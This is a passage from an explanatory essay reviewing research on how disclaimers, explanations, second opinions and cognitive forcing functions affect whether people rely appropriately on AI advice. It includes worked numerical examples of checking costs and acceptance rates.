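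A general disclaimer is even less specific. Bo and colleagues showed one group the same reminder under every piece of advice, telling them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. On the law school questions, this was the only one of the three modifications that significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. This is surprising, because a reminder that never changes can't indicate which advice is wrong. The reminder may have prompted people to use knowledge they already had.

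I wouldn't put much weight on this result. When people estimated the contents of jars, the disclaimer made them move less far towards the model's figure but didn't help them choose between good and bad advice. On the law school questions, the share of right answers didn't differ significantly between the groups. Each person saw the disclaimer four times, and Bo and colleagues expect it to lose its effect on people who see it every day.

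### Explanations

An explanation can help people notice a system's mistake, but it can also make the mistake more convincing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists explanations that point to features of a case, or that give similar examples, among the measures with no explicit effect on appropriate reliance. It reports a positive effect from a study of deductive explanations.

Whether an explanation helps may depend largely on whether checking it is easier than solving the problem. If an assistant warns that two meetings clash and shows both calendar entries, the user can confirm this in seconds. If a system calls a mole malignant and highlights its left edge, most people can't tell whether the edge supports the diagnosis. Bo and colleagues therefore recommend helping users verify a system's advice, which doesn't require making the whole system transparent. A good explanation lowers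 the cost of a check. If it cuts that cost from $8 to $2, then under the checking rule it is worth checking any answer that is less than 98% likely to be right, rather than less than 92%.

A system's explanation can be wrong when its answer is right, and vice versa. The review cites research by Morrison and others on both cases. A careful user who finds a flaw in the explanation might reject a correct answer.

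Nizri and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang and others in which confidence scores improved trust calibration, but explanations of single predictions had no noticeable effect. The confidence scores alone didn't improve joint decisions, which also depended on whether people knew enough to make up for the model's errors.

### Second opinions

The review also counts two studies of second opinions among the positive results. A second opinion separates cases by whether the two sources agree. If two systems each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 68% of the questions and be right on 94% of those. When they disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right. A user with the $8 check could accept the answers on which the systems agree and check the rest.

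But this works only if the mistakes are independent. If both systems are wrong together on 12% of the questions, as might happen with models trained on much the same text, they will agree on 84% of the questions and be right on only 86% of those. That is below 92%, so the user should still check everything. Answers from the same chatbot in separate conversations may be even less independent.

### Asking people to think first

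Designers can also change when people see the advice. A "cognitive forcing function" is a feature that makes people engage with a problem, for example by requiring their own answer before showing the system's. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of decision support for managing diabetes, explains that such features are used because people often think quickly and intuitively, and may ignore explanations or barely engage with them. The review lists cognitive forcing as having a positive influence. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others in which such features reduced over-reliance.

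Bo and colleagues tested a milder version called an implicit answer. For the law school questions, the model gave reasons for an option without naming it. For the jars, it gave every step of a calculation except the last. People who saw these hints resisted bad advice more often on both tasks. But on the jars, they were also more likely to ignore good advice altogether, perhaps because they didn't think the last step was worth the effort.

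Bo and colleagues had all participants, including the control group, answer before seeing any advice, because they thought paid participants with no interest in the task might otherwise accept whatever they saw. Their results therefore show what each modification adds for people who have already thought about the problem. For people who see the advice straight away, a disclaimer or hint might have more effect, or less if they don't read it.

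Thinking first didn't make participants good judges of their own decisions. In some conditions, their confidence rose more when they chose wrongly between their own answer and the model's than when they chose correctly, so they would have had little reason to go back and check.

### Why the results conflict

Raees and Papangelis count seven positive influences on appropriate reliance among the studies they review, five negative ones and six with no explicit effect. The negative influences include difficult tasks, a poor first impression of the system and the user's knowledge of the subject. These are mostly circumstances of use rather than features that a designer adds, so the count doesn't mean that five designs made reliance worse. Some studies also appear on more than one list. The study by Buçinca and others is on the positive list for cognitive forcing and on the no-effect list for explanations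 based on examples.

The results also conflict because some designs only make people accept less advice, whereas others help them tell right advice from wrong. Suppose people accept 80% of a system's right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. One design lowers both rates by 20 points, and another lowers only the rate for wrong advice, to 40%. The table shows how often people would make the right choice, by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice.

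| Share of advice that is right | Original design | Less acceptance overall | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | 60% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 20% | 48% | 60% | 64% |

Both designs look equally successful if a researcher measures only over-reliance, since people accept 40% of wrong advice with either. But lowering acceptance of all advice, right or wrong, helps when most advice is wrong, makes no difference when half of it is, and does harm when nearly all of it is right. Many experiments, like the one with hotel reviews, use advice that is wrong half the time. A design that looks harmless or even helpful in such an experiment could make people worse off with an assistant that is right 95% of the time.

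Bo and colleagues divide the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, and this ratio has a similar weakness. If the rates fall from 60% and 40% to 30% and 10%, the ratio doubles from 1.5 to 3. Yet if half the advice is right, people still make the right choice 60% of the time.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Trust is the Same* that studies also differ in whether people see the advice before they decide. Studies differ in how much is at stake, too. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people weigh the effort of thinking against what they stand to gain from it, and are less likely to over-rely on advice when a right answer matters a lot to them. A warning might therefore work on someone about to email their boss but fail on a paid participant sorting tweets.

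### Time and annoyance

Even when a measure improves people's decisions, its drawbacks may outweigh the benefit. People took significantly longer to process Bo and colleagues' implicit answers than plain advice. Their shaded words made the advice seem worse without improving the balance between right and wrong advice that people followed. Constant warnings can also lead to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore them.

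Suppose a product makes its user pause and think before each of a hundred answers. Each pause costs $2 in time, and pausing prevents one error in ten. The pauses would cost $200 in total and save $190, leaving the user $10 worse off. If the product required a pause only on the 40 unusual questions, the pauses would cost $80 and save $160.

A product that asks people to pause on unusual questions has to identify those questions. If it relies on the model's own confidence, it will interrupt people at the wrong moments whenever that confidence is miscalibrated, and if the model is overconfident, it will let through the errors that most needed checking. A designer could instead have the product ask for a pause before payments and deletions, which it can recognise without any estimate from the model.
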